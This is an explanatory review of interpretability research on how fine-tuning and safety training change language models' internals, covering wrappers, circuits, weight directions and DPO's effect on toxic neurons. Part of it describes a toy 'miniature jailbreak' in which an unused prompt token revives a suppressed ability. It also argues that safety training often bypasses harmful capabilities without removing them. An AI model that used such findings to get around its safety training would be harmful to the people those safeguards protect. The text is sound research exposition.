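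The control reached perfect accuracy only at the higher of two learning rates, after 4,500 steps. Fine-tuned models whose pretraining had included plenty of *b*'s recovered the old ability in 100 to 1,000 steps, even when their behaviour had shown no sign of it. Recovery took 3,000 steps when *b*'s had been rare, only a third fewer than the control. The wrapper claim matters most in this condition, so pruning is the stronger evidence for wrappers.

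Jain and colleagues tried to make the old ability harder to recover in two further experiments. In one, they trained the model to give the number of *b*'s whenever the prompt asked for *a*'s. Reverse fine-tuning was about as quick as before, and probes still found the number of *a*'s.

In the other, three different tokens meant "count" in pretraining, but two of them appeared only with *a*. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count *b*'s using the third token. Afterward, the model failed to count *a*'s when the prompt used that token but counted them perfectly with either of the other two, as long as *b* had been common enough in pretraining. They treat this as a miniature jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training.

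### Stories without twists

Counting letters is a long way from ordinary language, so Jain and colleagues repeated the tests on models with 91 million parameters that wrote children's stories. The training stories came from TinyStories, a dataset that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated, with labels for features such as a twist or a bad ending. After pretraining, the researchers tried to remove the ability to write twists in three ways:

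- Filtering fine-tuned the model only on stories without twists.
- Filtering with randomisation also added the instruction "Twist" to some of these stories, so the model learned to ignore it.
- Filtering with mix and match used "Twist" as the label for a different feature, foreshadowing.

They then trained the models on stories that all had twists. The control model's pretraining data had contained no stories with twists. For the higher of two learning rates, the table shows the percentage of generated stories that a classifier with 92% accuracy labeled as having a twist.

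| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering with randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering with mix and match | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Control, no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Randomisation gives the fairest comparison, because the randomisation model and the control both started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the figure was 56% for the randomisation model and 31% for the control. Filtering alone had not removed the behaviour, so its quick return after filtering is weak evidence. The percentages are also noisy. With mix and match, for example, the figure fell from 88% to 50%.

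The loss on stories with twists, a smoother measure, fell within 30 to 300 steps for the fine-tuned models, to a level that the control never reached. Probes also showed that fine-tuning removed only a little of the information about whether a story had a twist.

By 3,000 steps, the control model wrote twists as often as the other models, although it had seen none in pretraining. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a behaviour that pretraining did not include. The control may have assembled this behaviour from other things it had learned about stories, and the experiment doesn't show whether it needed any new representations.

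### When fine-tuning changed more

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned with learning rates 10 to 1,000 times lower than those used in pretraining, a range they chose because it is common in practice. Higher rates degraded old abilities more, particularly when those abilities were only weakly relevant to the new task.

The compiled models show this most clearly because their original contents are known exactly. At a learning rate of 0.001, with no shortcut in the data, the model reached only 27% on counting *b*'s. At 0.01 it reached 98.8%, and its attention picked out *b*'s as well as *a*'s. The compiled program contained no count of *b*'s, so this count was new to the model, even if training built it from letter identities that the program already encoded. Brief reverse fine-tuning could still revive the *a*-counter. At 0.1 the model counted *b*'s perfectly, but reverse fine-tuning no longer revived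 the *a*-counter.

When the shortcut always held, the model did not learn a working *b*-counter even at the highest rate. It scored 100% on strings with the shortcut and 0.7% on strings without it. In these experiments, wrappers therefore depended heavily on data that made the old ability easy to reuse.

On another compiled task, whether the model reused its old solution seems to have depended on the learning rate. The original program sorted the letters in a string and then read off the one at a given rank. Fine-tuning trained the model to return the letter at a different rank. At the lowest rate, 0.0001, the model kept the sorting step, changed only what it read off, and scored 91%. Learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01 damaged the sorting step, and the model scored 29% and 53%. The highest learning rate also damaged it, but the model scored 99%, so it must have found another way to solve the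 task.

### Theories with fixed features

The simplest theory of fine-tuning is that it creates no new representations. Xue and colleagues assume this in their model *f*(*h*(*x*)), where fine-tuning learns *f* and leaves the pretrained representations *h* unchanged. In their analysis *f* is linear, so it can only combine what *h* already provides. A wrapper fits this model easily, with *h* supplying the number of *a*'s and *f* adding one.

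Xue and colleagues give three reasons for the assumption. People often train just a small output layer on a frozen model. Earlier work suggests that fine-tuning a whole language model behaves largely like training a linear model on fixed features. Finally, Xue and colleagues' predictions held up when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights.

The second reason is weaker evidence about representations than it seems, because the fixed features in that work are gradients, not the activations that probes and steering use. Gradients describe how the output would respond to a small change in each weight. On the third reason, Xue and colleagues acknowledge that representations change when the whole model is trained. For those experiments they used the pretrained model's activations as a stand-in, and a measure computed from these activations correlated strongly with the results. This is good evidence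 that pretrained representations matter a great deal, but it does not rule out that new ones formed.

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, treat fixed features as one end of a range. They analyse a very simple network in which each input feature has its own path to the output, so that fine-tuning has to decide how much weight $\beta_d$ to give to each feature *d*. Usually many choices fit the fine-tuning data equally well, and training settles on the one with the smallest penalty. At the "lazy" end of the range, where training mostly reuses what is there, the penalty can take the form

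$$\sum_d \frac{(\beta_d^{\text{fine-tuned}})^2}{|\beta_d^{\text{pretrained}}|}$$

The penalty for giving a feature a weight of 1 is 0.25 if its weight after pretraining was 4, and 100 if it was 0.01. The network therefore reuses features that already had large weights and almost never adds a new one. At the "rich" end, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, so a new feature is penalized no more than an old one, and training favors solutions that use few features. Anguita and colleagues prove that a network cannot get the full benefit of both effects, although there is a useful middle ground where it both reuses and refines old features.

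Where a network falls in this range depends on the size of its weights before pretraining, especially the size of the earlier layer's weights relative to the later layer's. In this simple network, that ratio doesn't affect the function the network learns in pretraining, but it does affect how fine-tuning proceeds. Two networks could therefore behave identically after pretraining, yet one would reuse its features during fine-tuning while the other learned new ones.

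Experiments on an image classifier gave a similar result. The researchers pretrained it on 98 types of image and fine-tuned it on two more, and it generalised better when the weights in its early layers had started out smaller. However, they did not control how much the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks had in common, and the theory covers only the simple network.

### A proof that fine-tuning can add a feature

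Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, prove that a network can learn a feature it lacked after pretraining and keep its old features intact. Each hidden neuron in their network measures the input *x* along one direction *w* and passes the result on if it is positive. This operation is called a ReLU, σ(*z*) = max(0, *z*). The correct answer is a sum of *m* + 1 such features:

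$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{m+1} \sigma(w_i^{*} \cdot x)$$

The network has the same form, except that it multiplies each neuron's output by a trainable weight. Pretraining has already found the first *m* directions exactly. The last neuron starts with a random direction and a very small length, and fine-tuning must turn it towards the missing direction $w_{m+1}^{*}$. Boursier and Flammarion assume that the inputs are Gaussian and the directions are at right angles to each other, so the pretrained neurons' outputs are statistically independent of the input's value along the missing direction. Fine-tuning therefore creates a new feature in a strict sense, because the pretrained features could not have represented it.

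"Two-timescale" means the output weights learn much faster than the hidden neurons. In the limit the proof considers, the output weights are always optimal for the current neurons. Each neuron then keeps its length and can only turn, at a speed proportional to 1/‖*w*‖². For the same pull from the data, a neuron of length 0.01 turns 10,000 times as fast as one of length 1. As the new neuron's initial length approaches zero, it becomes the only one that moves. The old neurons' output weights shift at first to make up for the missing feature, then return to their correct values as the new neuron aligns with that feature.

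The theorem says that, with high probability, the cosine similarity between the new neuron and the missing direction satisfies

$$\cos(w_{m+1}(t),\, w_{m+1}^{*}) \;\ge\; 1 - e^{-c(t - Cm)} \quad \text{for } t \ge Cm$$

where *t* is training time and *c* and *C* are constants. After a delay proportional to the number of old features, the error shrinks exponentially. The number of training examples needed is proportional to *d*, the dimension of the input, however many features the network already has. Learning all of the features from scratch would take at least on the order of *m* × *d* examples.

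The proof needs strong assumptions:

- The inputs are Gaussian, the labels contain no noise, and the target directions all have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another.
- Pretraining has recovered all but one of the features perfectly.
- There is exactly one spare neuron, and its initial length shrinks to zero.
- The input dimension is at least on the order of *m*². Otherwise the new neuron may start too close to a wrong solution and get stuck there.
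- The output layer learns infinitely faster than the hidden layer.

Boursier and Flammarion relaxed several of these assumptions in experiments with 20 old features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples. The target directions were random and no longer at right angles, and the output layer's learning rate was 1,000 times the hidden layer's. The network still learned the new feature and hardly disturbed the old ones. When only the output layer was trained, the network could not learn the new feature at all.

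Ordinary fine-tuning, with one learning rate for every layer, distorted the old features and did worse on new data. Even a very small distortion, which left the old and new directions with a cosine similarity of about 99.7%, did damage. A network that had gone through real pretraining needed more examples and more training but showed the same pattern.

### A new neuron can look like a wrapper

The theorem complicates the evidence from pruning. At the end of training in Boursier and Flammarion's setting, the old neurons and their output weights have returned to their pretrained values, and one new neuron carries a feature that the pretrained network did not have. Removing that neuron would restore the pretrained network exactly, so by the pruning test it looks like a wrapper, a small, local change over an intact ability.

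Reverse fine-tuning has the same limitation, because it measures whether an old ability survived, not whether a new one formed alongside it. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, pruning and behaviour together identify a true wrapper. The fine-tuned model got every *b*-count wrong once the shortcut was gone, so it can't have built a working *b*-counter. Without such a test, the old ability's survival supports reweighting, recruitment and creation about equally well.

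Jain and colleagues argue that a model pretrained on a huge web corpus is unlikely to lack any ability relevant to its fine-tuning. If they are right, wrappers should be at least as common in large models as in these small ones. But their results varied with the learning rate and with what the data rewarded, and they tested only supervised training on models of up to 91 million parameters. The theorem shows that creation is possible, but under conditions that no developer's training run meets. Nobody has a list of what pretraining put in a full-size model, so the only option is to compare its internals before and after fine-tuning.

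## Circuits and weights before and after fine-tuning

Researchers compare a large model before and after fine-tuning mainly by looking for the circuit that performs a task in each version, or by looking directly at how the weights have changed. The results so far seem to depend on how well the base model could already do the task. Fine-tuning mostly strengthened the existing circuit when the base model did fairly well, but it changed the connections between components much more when the base model usually failed.

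### Activation patching

Activation patching tests what a component does by copying its activations from one run of a model into another. In the clean run, for example, a model reads "The key is in Box M, the lamp is in Box R, the coin is in Box T. Box R contains the" and correctly continues with "lamp". In the corrupted run, the last sentence is about Box T instead, and the model answers "coin". The experimenter repeats the corrupted run but replaces one component's activations with those from the clean run. If the answer changes to "lamp", that component carries enough information to determine the answer.

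*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024)<!-- --> calls this denoising and distinguishes it from noising, which copies corrupted activations into the clean run.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* explains that denoising shows which activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while noising shows which are necessary to maintain it. The results can differ when two components carry the same information, because either one may be sufficient to restore the behaviour while neither is necessary to maintain it.

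Patching can also show what kind of information a component carries. Suppose a second prompt reads "The book is in Box K, the sock is in Box D, the ring is in Box M. Box M contains the", and the experimenter copies a component's activations from this run into the run on the original prompt about the lamp. If the component carries the answer itself, the model should output "ring". If it carries the label M, the model should output "key", which is in Box M in the original prompt. If it carries the answer's position, third in the list, the model should output "coin".

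The same technique works between two models. The experimenter gives both the same prompt and copies activations from one into the other to test whether the second model can use what the first computed.

Du and colleagues used both forms to study facts in Llama 3.1 8B. They first copied activations from true statements into false ones, one layer and token at a time, and mapped where this moved the model's verdict towards "TRUE". The maps for the base and Instruct models had a correlation of at least 0.98 on each of seven datasets. But the two models can still encode information differently at the same location. As described earlier, copying activations from the base model into the fine-tuned versions almost always worked, while copying in the opposite direction often failed.

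### How Llama-7B keeps track of boxes

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) carried out the founding study of a circuit before and after fine-tuning. They tested entity tracking with prompts like the one about the lamp but with seven boxes, so guessing among the objects would be right 14% of the time. They compared the base model, Llama-7B, with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna was fine-tuned on user conversations. Goat and FLoat were fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat with LoRA and FLoat by updating all the weights. Goat and FLoat both did better than the base model on the box task, though neither was fine-tuned on it.

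The researchers looked for a circuit made of attention heads, the separate units within each attention block. They replaced activations along one path at a time with activations from a scrambled prompt and kept the paths where this most reduced the probability of the correct answer. They started from the heads that directly affect the output and worked backwards. After removing heads that contributed less than 1%, they had 72 heads in four groups:

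- 5 structure readers collect information at the place where the list mentions the box in question.
- 20 position detectors pick this up at the final mention of the box and work out where the answer is in the list.
- 7 position transmitters carry the position to the last token.
- 40 value fetchers use it to find the right object and copy it to the output.

Patching with prompts like the one about the ring supported these roles for the last three groups, but the structure readers' role is a guess based on where they attend.

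To test the circuit, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output and measured the model's accuracy. They then repeated the test on the fine-tuned models with the same 72 heads. Random sets of 72 heads scored about zero.

| Model | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of the base circuit alone | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B (base) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 100% |
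| Vicuna | 0.67 | 0.65 | 97% |
| Goat | 0.82 | 0.73 | 89% |
| FLoat | 0.82 | 0.72 | 88% |

The shares of full-model accuracy that the old circuit recovers in Goat and FLoat overstate its role in the improvement. If the circuit's accuracy had stayed at 0.66 in Goat, it would still have recovered 80% of the full model's accuracy. Fine-tuning raised Goat's accuracy by 16 points, but the base circuit alone gained only 7. Vicuna hardly improved, so its 97% shows that the circuit survived but is little evidence of how a model gets better.

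### The heads outside the base circuit

Prakash and colleagues then searched for the circuits in Goat and FLoat separately. Each circuit had 175 heads in the same four roles, including 54 of the 72 heads in the base circuit. They conclude that fine-tuning added components to the circuit. But the difference in size partly reflects their choices, because their method has no natural cut-off, and before pruning they kept 90 heads for the base model and 200 for each fine-tuned model.

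The extra heads may not have needed fine-tuning to be useful. When the researchers ran the Goat circuit alone in the base model, with its original weights, accuracy was 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the whole base model. They suspect that some of the heads they had switched off normally push the model away from the right answer. If so, fine-tuning could have improved accuracy considerably just by weakening those heads' effect. But running the FLoat circuit alone in the base model raised accuracy only to 0.69, so the evidence is mixed.

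To find the source of the improvement, they patched activations from Goat and FLoat into the base model, one group of heads at a time. Patching the value fetchers alone raised the base model's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Patching the position transmitters also improved accuracy substantially. The base model could therefore use what the fine-tuned heads produced, which was often not true of facts in Du and colleagues' experiments.

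The value fetchers come last in the circuit, so their output also reflects any improvement in the earlier steps. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes more generally that activation patching finds where a signal takes effect while the model runs.

The weights that fine-tuning changed may lie outside the patched heads. Those heads came from the larger Goat and FLoat circuits, so the result does not show that the original 40 value fetchers account for the whole gain. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the gain comes from both better old heads and additional ones.

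Of the three hypotheses, reweighting fits this case best, because the heads pass on the same kind of information for the same purpose, only more effectively. The study covers one task and three fine-tuned models, and the researchers say it would take more of both to tell whether the pattern is typical.

Existing mechanisms can also return after damage. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on corrupted data for a number-comparison task, then retrained it on the original data. After three passes through the data, the model had relearned its original mechanism, with the same attention heads and feed-forward blocks in the same roles as before.

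### When the base model fails the task

Llama-7B was already right about two thirds of the time before fine-tuning. Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, 2025) argue that such cases favour the conclusion that fine-tuning only enhances what is already there. They instead chose five kinds of maths problem that their base models usually got wrong: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions. In Pythia-1.4B, their main model, full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 18.3% to 79.2% on sums with numbers up to 300, and from 15.7% to 91.5% on number sequences.

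They describe a circuit as a network of nodes (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) and edges (the connections through which one node's output affects a later node). Patching every edge separately would take too long, so they estimate each edge's effect. They take the difference between the edge's activations on a clean and a corrupted prompt, and multiply it by the average rate at which the loss changes with the activation between the two. For instance, if the activation differs by 2 and the loss changes by 0.3 per unit, the edge scores 0.6. The circuit consists of the top 5% of edges.

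These circuits reproduced more than 70% of the full model's performance throughout training, and usually more than 80%. This was true even before fine-tuning, because a circuit can match the full model even when most of the model's answers are wrong. The base model's circuits were also much more stable when the problems changed than those of a network with random weights. Pretraining had apparently produced some organised circuitry for arithmetic, though it rarely gave the right answer.

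Wang and colleagues found new circuits at successive checkpoints during fine-tuning and calculated a rate of change for nodes and edges separately:

$$\text{rate of change} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n\,N}$$

Here *N* is the number of nodes or edges in the initial circuit, *n* is the number of intervals between checkpoints, and each *c* is the number of these that enter or leave the circuit during one interval. If a circuit starts with 200 edges, and 60 enter or leave in the first interval and 20 in the second, the rate is the average of 30% and 10%, or 20%.

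Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes in the three tasks the researchers describe in most detail. Most of the changed edges were in the middle layers, and most of the added nodes were in the middle and later layers. The early layers changed very little. Edges also changed more than nodes under full fine-tuning, under LoRA and two other methods that train few parameters, and in larger models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters.

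This pattern looks more like recruitment than reweighting. The sources of information mostly stayed the same, but later components came to depend on earlier ones whose output had previously made little difference to them. If fine-tuning had only made existing representations more or less active, the same components should have kept passing information along the same connections.

The comparison between nodes and edges calls for caution, though. Every component can already read the output of every earlier one through the residual stream, so an edge can count as "new" just because fine-tuning strengthened it enough to move its score into the top 5%. Edges are also far more numerous than nodes, and a node stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does, so some of the difference between how much nodes and edges change would probably appear even if the scores changed at random. And because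 a node is a component rather than a representation, an attention head can remain in the circuit while the information it carries changes.

A practical test suggests that the changed edges are more than a measurement artefact. Wang and colleagues trained new LoRA models with larger adapters in the five layers where edges had changed most. These models scored 82.7% on sums up to 300, compared with 77.5% when the larger adapters went into five random layers. On sequences, the scores were 92.2% and 81.7%. Edge changes therefore help locate where the model needs to adapt, although they don't show what it learns there.

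### Newly active attention heads

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, report a larger role for additional components. They identified circuits separately in base models and in versions trained to reason at length, and called a head "emergent" if it was active only in the trained model's circuit. In models trained on the written reasoning of the larger model DeepSeek R1, about two thirds of the base circuit's heads and all of its feed-forward blocks remained active, but many other heads also became active. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions had a similar effect, with about half of the new heads appearing in the first 100 steps. Reinforcement learning activated relatively few new heads, and many of these later dropped out of the circuit.

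Switching off emergent heads gave inconsistent results. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In the 7-billion-parameter version, it raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. After supervised fine-tuning of another model, switching off about ten emergent heads brought scores close to zero. But switching off heads from a circuit for trivia questions also brought scores close to zero in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which suggests that general damage can cause such a collapse.

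An emergent head was already in the base model, with weights from pretraining, and may have been doing something else there. Park and colleagues also used different text to find each circuit, taking the opening of a typical answer from each model. Some heads may have appeared only because "Okay, so I have this problem" requires different processing from the opening of a textbook solution.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that individual components of a circuit can change during pretraining while the overall algorithm stays the same. So even a real change of heads after fine-tuning does not necessarily mean that the model solves the task in a new way. Checking this requires testing what each component does, as in the tests for the boxes.

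### New directions in the weights

Circuits show which components matter, but fine-tuning acts on the weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared weight matrices before and after training by their singular value decompositions, the ranked pairs of directions that the 13-parameter method also relies on. They found that LoRA often adds strong directions unlike any in the pretrained matrix. They call these intruder dimensions. A direction $y_j$ in the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if

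$$\max_i \cos(y_j, x_i) < \varepsilon$$

where the $x_i$ are all the corresponding directions in the pretrained matrix and ε is a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a direction whose closest match has a cosine similarity of 0.2 is an intruder, and one whose closest match is at 0.95 is not.

The researchers examined the ten strongest directions in each matrix of RoBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned on six classification tasks, and of LLaMA models fine-tuned on mathematics, code or instructions. LoRA models usually had many intruders, though these tended to disappear when the adapters were very large. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had any, even with thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. LoRA and full fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on RoBERTa's six tasks.

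An intruder dimension is not necessarily a new representation, because it is identified by its low similarity to every pretrained direction. Shuttleworth and colleagues point out that adding a sufficiently strong random vector to a pretrained matrix also creates an intruder, even though the random vector represents nothing. A direction with low similarity to every pretrained direction can also still be a combination of them. In a space of *n* dimensions, an equal mixture of *n* perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of only 1/√*n* with each one, or about 0.016 when *n* is 4,096.

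A direction in the weights describes how the matrix maps variation along one input direction to an output direction. Whether this involves a new representation depends on what the input direction carries and what later layers do with the output. If the input already tracked some property in the base model, an intruder dimension may only send that information to a new place, which would be recruitment. Creation would require activations that track something new.

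The researchers tested what intruders contribute by weakening the strongest one in each matrix. In a LLaMA 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength lowered test accuracy by only 0.1% but undid a third of the damage that fine-tuning had done to the model's predictions of ordinary text. Across RoBERTa training runs, the number of intruders correlated strongly with this kind of forgetting (0.97) but not significantly with accuracy on the new task.

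This suggests that many intruders are largely a side effect of LoRA. But in a RoBERTa model with the smallest possible adapter, reducing them to 10% of their strength lowered accuracy by 18.7% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The adapter had so few directions available that each one probably encoded more of the task.

The absence of intruder dimensions also doesn't show that a model reused its pretrained representations. Full fine-tuning could build a new representation out of many small changes spread across layers, none of which would stand out in a single matrix. The entity-tracking results also suggest that different weights need not produce different circuits. Goat was trained with LoRA and FLoat without it, yet their circuits were very similar. Goat's circuit recovered 96% of FLoat's accuracy. However, Prakash and colleagues did not check either model for intruder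 dimensions.

### Training the same network from scratch

Comparing a pretrained network with one trained from random weights also shows what pretraining contributes. In *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task*, Dongyan Lin (2024) adapted a decision task from neuroscience for the small language model GPT-2. Each prompt gives numbers for the motion and colour of some dots, and a cue indicates which of the two should determine the model's choice of left or right. A network that started from random weights needed ten times as many examples as the pretrained one to reach the same accuracy.

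Switching off heads in later layers hurt the fine-tuned network most, while the network trained from scratch depended on first-layer heads that attended to the numbers. Lin hypothesises that the later heads learned general language processing in pretraining and that fine-tuning reused them. The evidence is largely qualitative and comes from a single task, but it shows that networks of the same design can learn the same task in quite different ways.

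### What a comparison of circuits can miss

Circuit studies need tasks with short, checkable answers, such as the contents of a box or the result of a sum, but much of what fine-tuning teaches does not have such answers. *Weight Patching* notes that in instruction following, changing the instruction may change the task itself, and that the probability of a few tokens is often too narrow a measure of whether the model is following the instruction. Learning to refuse a request or keep up a persona may involve changes that no study of arithmetic would reveal.

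*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that activation patching could lead to different conclusions depending on how researchers corrupt the prompt and measure the effect. Some types of corruption also seemed to push the model into states it would not normally enter, which may make the results unreliable.

Starting from the base model's circuit biases a study towards finding reuse, because running the old components in the fine-tuned model can show that they still work but cannot identify new components that have joined the circuit. In Goat, this approach left more than half of the improvement unexplained until the researchers searched the fine-tuned model separately. Even a separate search can miss new representations inside familiar components. Prakash and colleagues searched only among attention heads and left every feed-forward block switched on,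 so a feature that fine-tuning had created in one of those blocks would have counted as part of the old circuit. Finding it would require a method that compares features rather than components, such as a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of features for both models.

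## Safety training: toxic language, harm recognition and refusal

In the box and arithmetic tasks, fine-tuning helped a model answer correctly more often. Safety training often aims instead to stop a model from producing something it can already produce, such as insults or instructions for a weapon. It could do this by erasing the representations behind the behaviour, keeping them inactive, or adding something new that overrides them. The most detailed evidence concerns toxic language and the refusal of harmful requests.

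### What direct preference optimisation rewards

Much of the work on toxic language uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, $y_+$ is the preferred answer and $y_-$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to it. σ is the logistic function, as in a probe.

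DPO rewards the model for raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected answer's, compared with their starting ratio. If β is 1, both fractions are 1 before training, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. The loss would be just as low if both answers became less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability fell by a factor four times as large. With a smaller β, the model has to move further from its starting point before the loss levels off.

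This formula does not refer to the model's internal representations. A model could satisfy it whether it had lost every representation of insults or had kept them all but stopped using them.

### Toxic value vectors in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined which of these happens in GPT-2 medium, a small base model with 24 layers. They started from the feed-forward blocks. Each block contains 4,096 neurons, and its output is a sum with one term per neuron:

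$$\text{output} = \sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = g(k_i \cdot x)$$

The key vector $k_i$ determines which activations *x* switch the neuron on, and the function *g* turns the match between $k_i$ and *x* into the neuron's activation $m_i$. The neuron then adds its value vector $v_i$ to the residual stream. This makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely, so researchers can list the tokens that each value vector promotes.

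Lee and colleagues first used a dataset of about 560,000 online comments to train a linear probe to separate toxic comments from non-toxic ones. The probe used the last layer's activations, averaged over all the tokens in a comment, and classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. The researchers then selected the 128 value vectors in the feed-forward blocks whose directions were closest to the probe's. Several of these vectors promoted swear words, while others promoted milder insults such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

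To check that these vectors affect what the model writes, they subtracted one at a time from the last layer's activations while GPT-2 continued 1,199 prompts known to provoke very toxic text. An automated tool scored the toxicity of the continuations. They also measured the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, where higher perplexity means worse predictions. The table compares these interventions with DPO.

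| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| GPT-2, minus the probe's direction | 0.245 | 23.56 |
| GPT-2, minus one toxic value vector | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| GPT-2 after DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 |

The researchers set the strength of each subtraction so that perplexity would be close to the DPO model's. At that perplexity, subtracting a single value vector reduced toxicity about 60% as much as DPO did.

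For the DPO training, the researchers built 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's ordinary one, and the toxic continuation came from steering GPT-2 with the same toxicity probe. The training therefore penalised text that GPT-2 had produced when steered along the direction the researchers later studied, which may have favoured a solution involving that direction. Toxic text written by people might have had a more varied effect.

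DPO cut toxicity by more than half but hardly changed the weights. Every set of parameters in the trained model, including the toxic key and value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. Instead, the toxic neurons became less active. For example, GPT-2's most likely next word after "Holy" changed from a swear word to "cow".

Lee and colleagues explain the drop by a shift in the residual stream. A neuron adds a substantial amount of its value vector only when the activations match its key vector. In an invented example with two entries, a toxic neuron has the key (1, 2) and receives the activations (2, 1). The match is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, so the neuron is strongly active. If earlier layers now shift the activations by (−1, −1.5), they become (1, −0.5) and the match falls to 0. The neuron then adds almost nothing, although its key and value have not changed. In the trained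 GPT-2, activations at layer 19 had moved in a consistent direction, and far fewer of them triggered one of the most toxic neurons.

The shift came from tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers. Most of the value vectors in the layers just before had moved in the opposite direction to the shift, but they still contributed to it because a neuron that is "off" in GPT-2 usually has a slightly negative activation rather than zero. If training moves a value vector by −1 along some direction, and the neuron's activation is −0.1, the neuron's contribution along that direction changes by +0.1. Thousands of these small changes add up to the shift.

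On this account, DPO leaves the model's capacity for toxic text in place and trains the model to bypass it. Behaviour that is only suppressed can therefore return. As with the wrappers in small models, the old ability survives, but the change is spread thinly across the network instead of sitting in a few late neurons. Lee and colleagues suspect that the change is spread out because preference optimisation pushes the model to stay close to its starting point.

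### A test in four models

If DPO works by lowering the activations of toxic neurons, lowering them by hand should reproduce most of its effect. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this in GPT-2 medium and three larger models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B). They trained each model with DPO on the same kind of preference pairs. Then they took the pretrained version, set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO, and changed nothing else.

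Toxicity fell much less than it had under DPO. In GPT-2, it fell from 0.545 to 0.465, whereas DPO lowered it to 0.210. (These scores come from a different tool, so they do not match those in the table above.) The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. A stricter definition, which counted only neurons whose most promoted tokens included toxic words, gave even lower shares.

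To find the rest, Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron's output pointed along the toxicity probe before and after training. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons pushed less towards toxicity, and the others pushed more. These changes were small, and the reductions modestly outweighed the increases.

They then sorted the neurons that had reduced toxicity into four groups, based on whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the neuron's activation was positive or negative before training. The examples in the table are invented and assume a value vector of length 1 that points exactly along or against the toxicity direction. The last two columns give each group's real share of all the neurons that reduced toxicity.

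| Value vector | Example activation, before → after | Push towards toxicity, before → after | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.50 → 0.45 | 0.50 → 0.45 | 25.4% | 6.9% |
| Toxic | −0.10 → −0.15 | −0.10 → −0.15 | 24.4% | 39.1% |
| Anti-toxic | 0.50 → 0.55 | −0.50 → −0.55 | 24.6% | 3.2% |
| Anti-toxic | −0.10 → −0.05 | 0.10 → 0.05 | 25.5% | 50.9% |

Toxic neurons become less active, and anti-toxic neurons become more active. "Anti-toxic" describes the geometry of a neuron's value vector, and doesn't necessarily mean that the neuron represents kindness or politeness. When Yang and colleagues reversed the sign of some of these vectors, the reversed vectors promoted swear words, so anti-toxic neurons may encode the same thing as toxic neurons with the sign flipped. If an anti-toxic neuron's activation started out negative, "more active" only means closer to zero.

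Yang and colleagues measured the neuron groups' combined effect by setting them to their post-DPO activations in the pretrained model, adding one group at a time. In Llama, the roughly 60,000 toxic neurons with positive activations produced only 3% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. Adding the anti-toxic neurons with negative activations raised this to 12%, the toxic neurons with negative activations to 41%, and the remaining anti-toxic neurons to 85%. In GPT-2, the first two groups produced 98% of the reduction. In GPT-2 and Mistral, all four groups together reduced toxicity more than DPO did, probably because they exclude the neurons whose changes increase toxicity.

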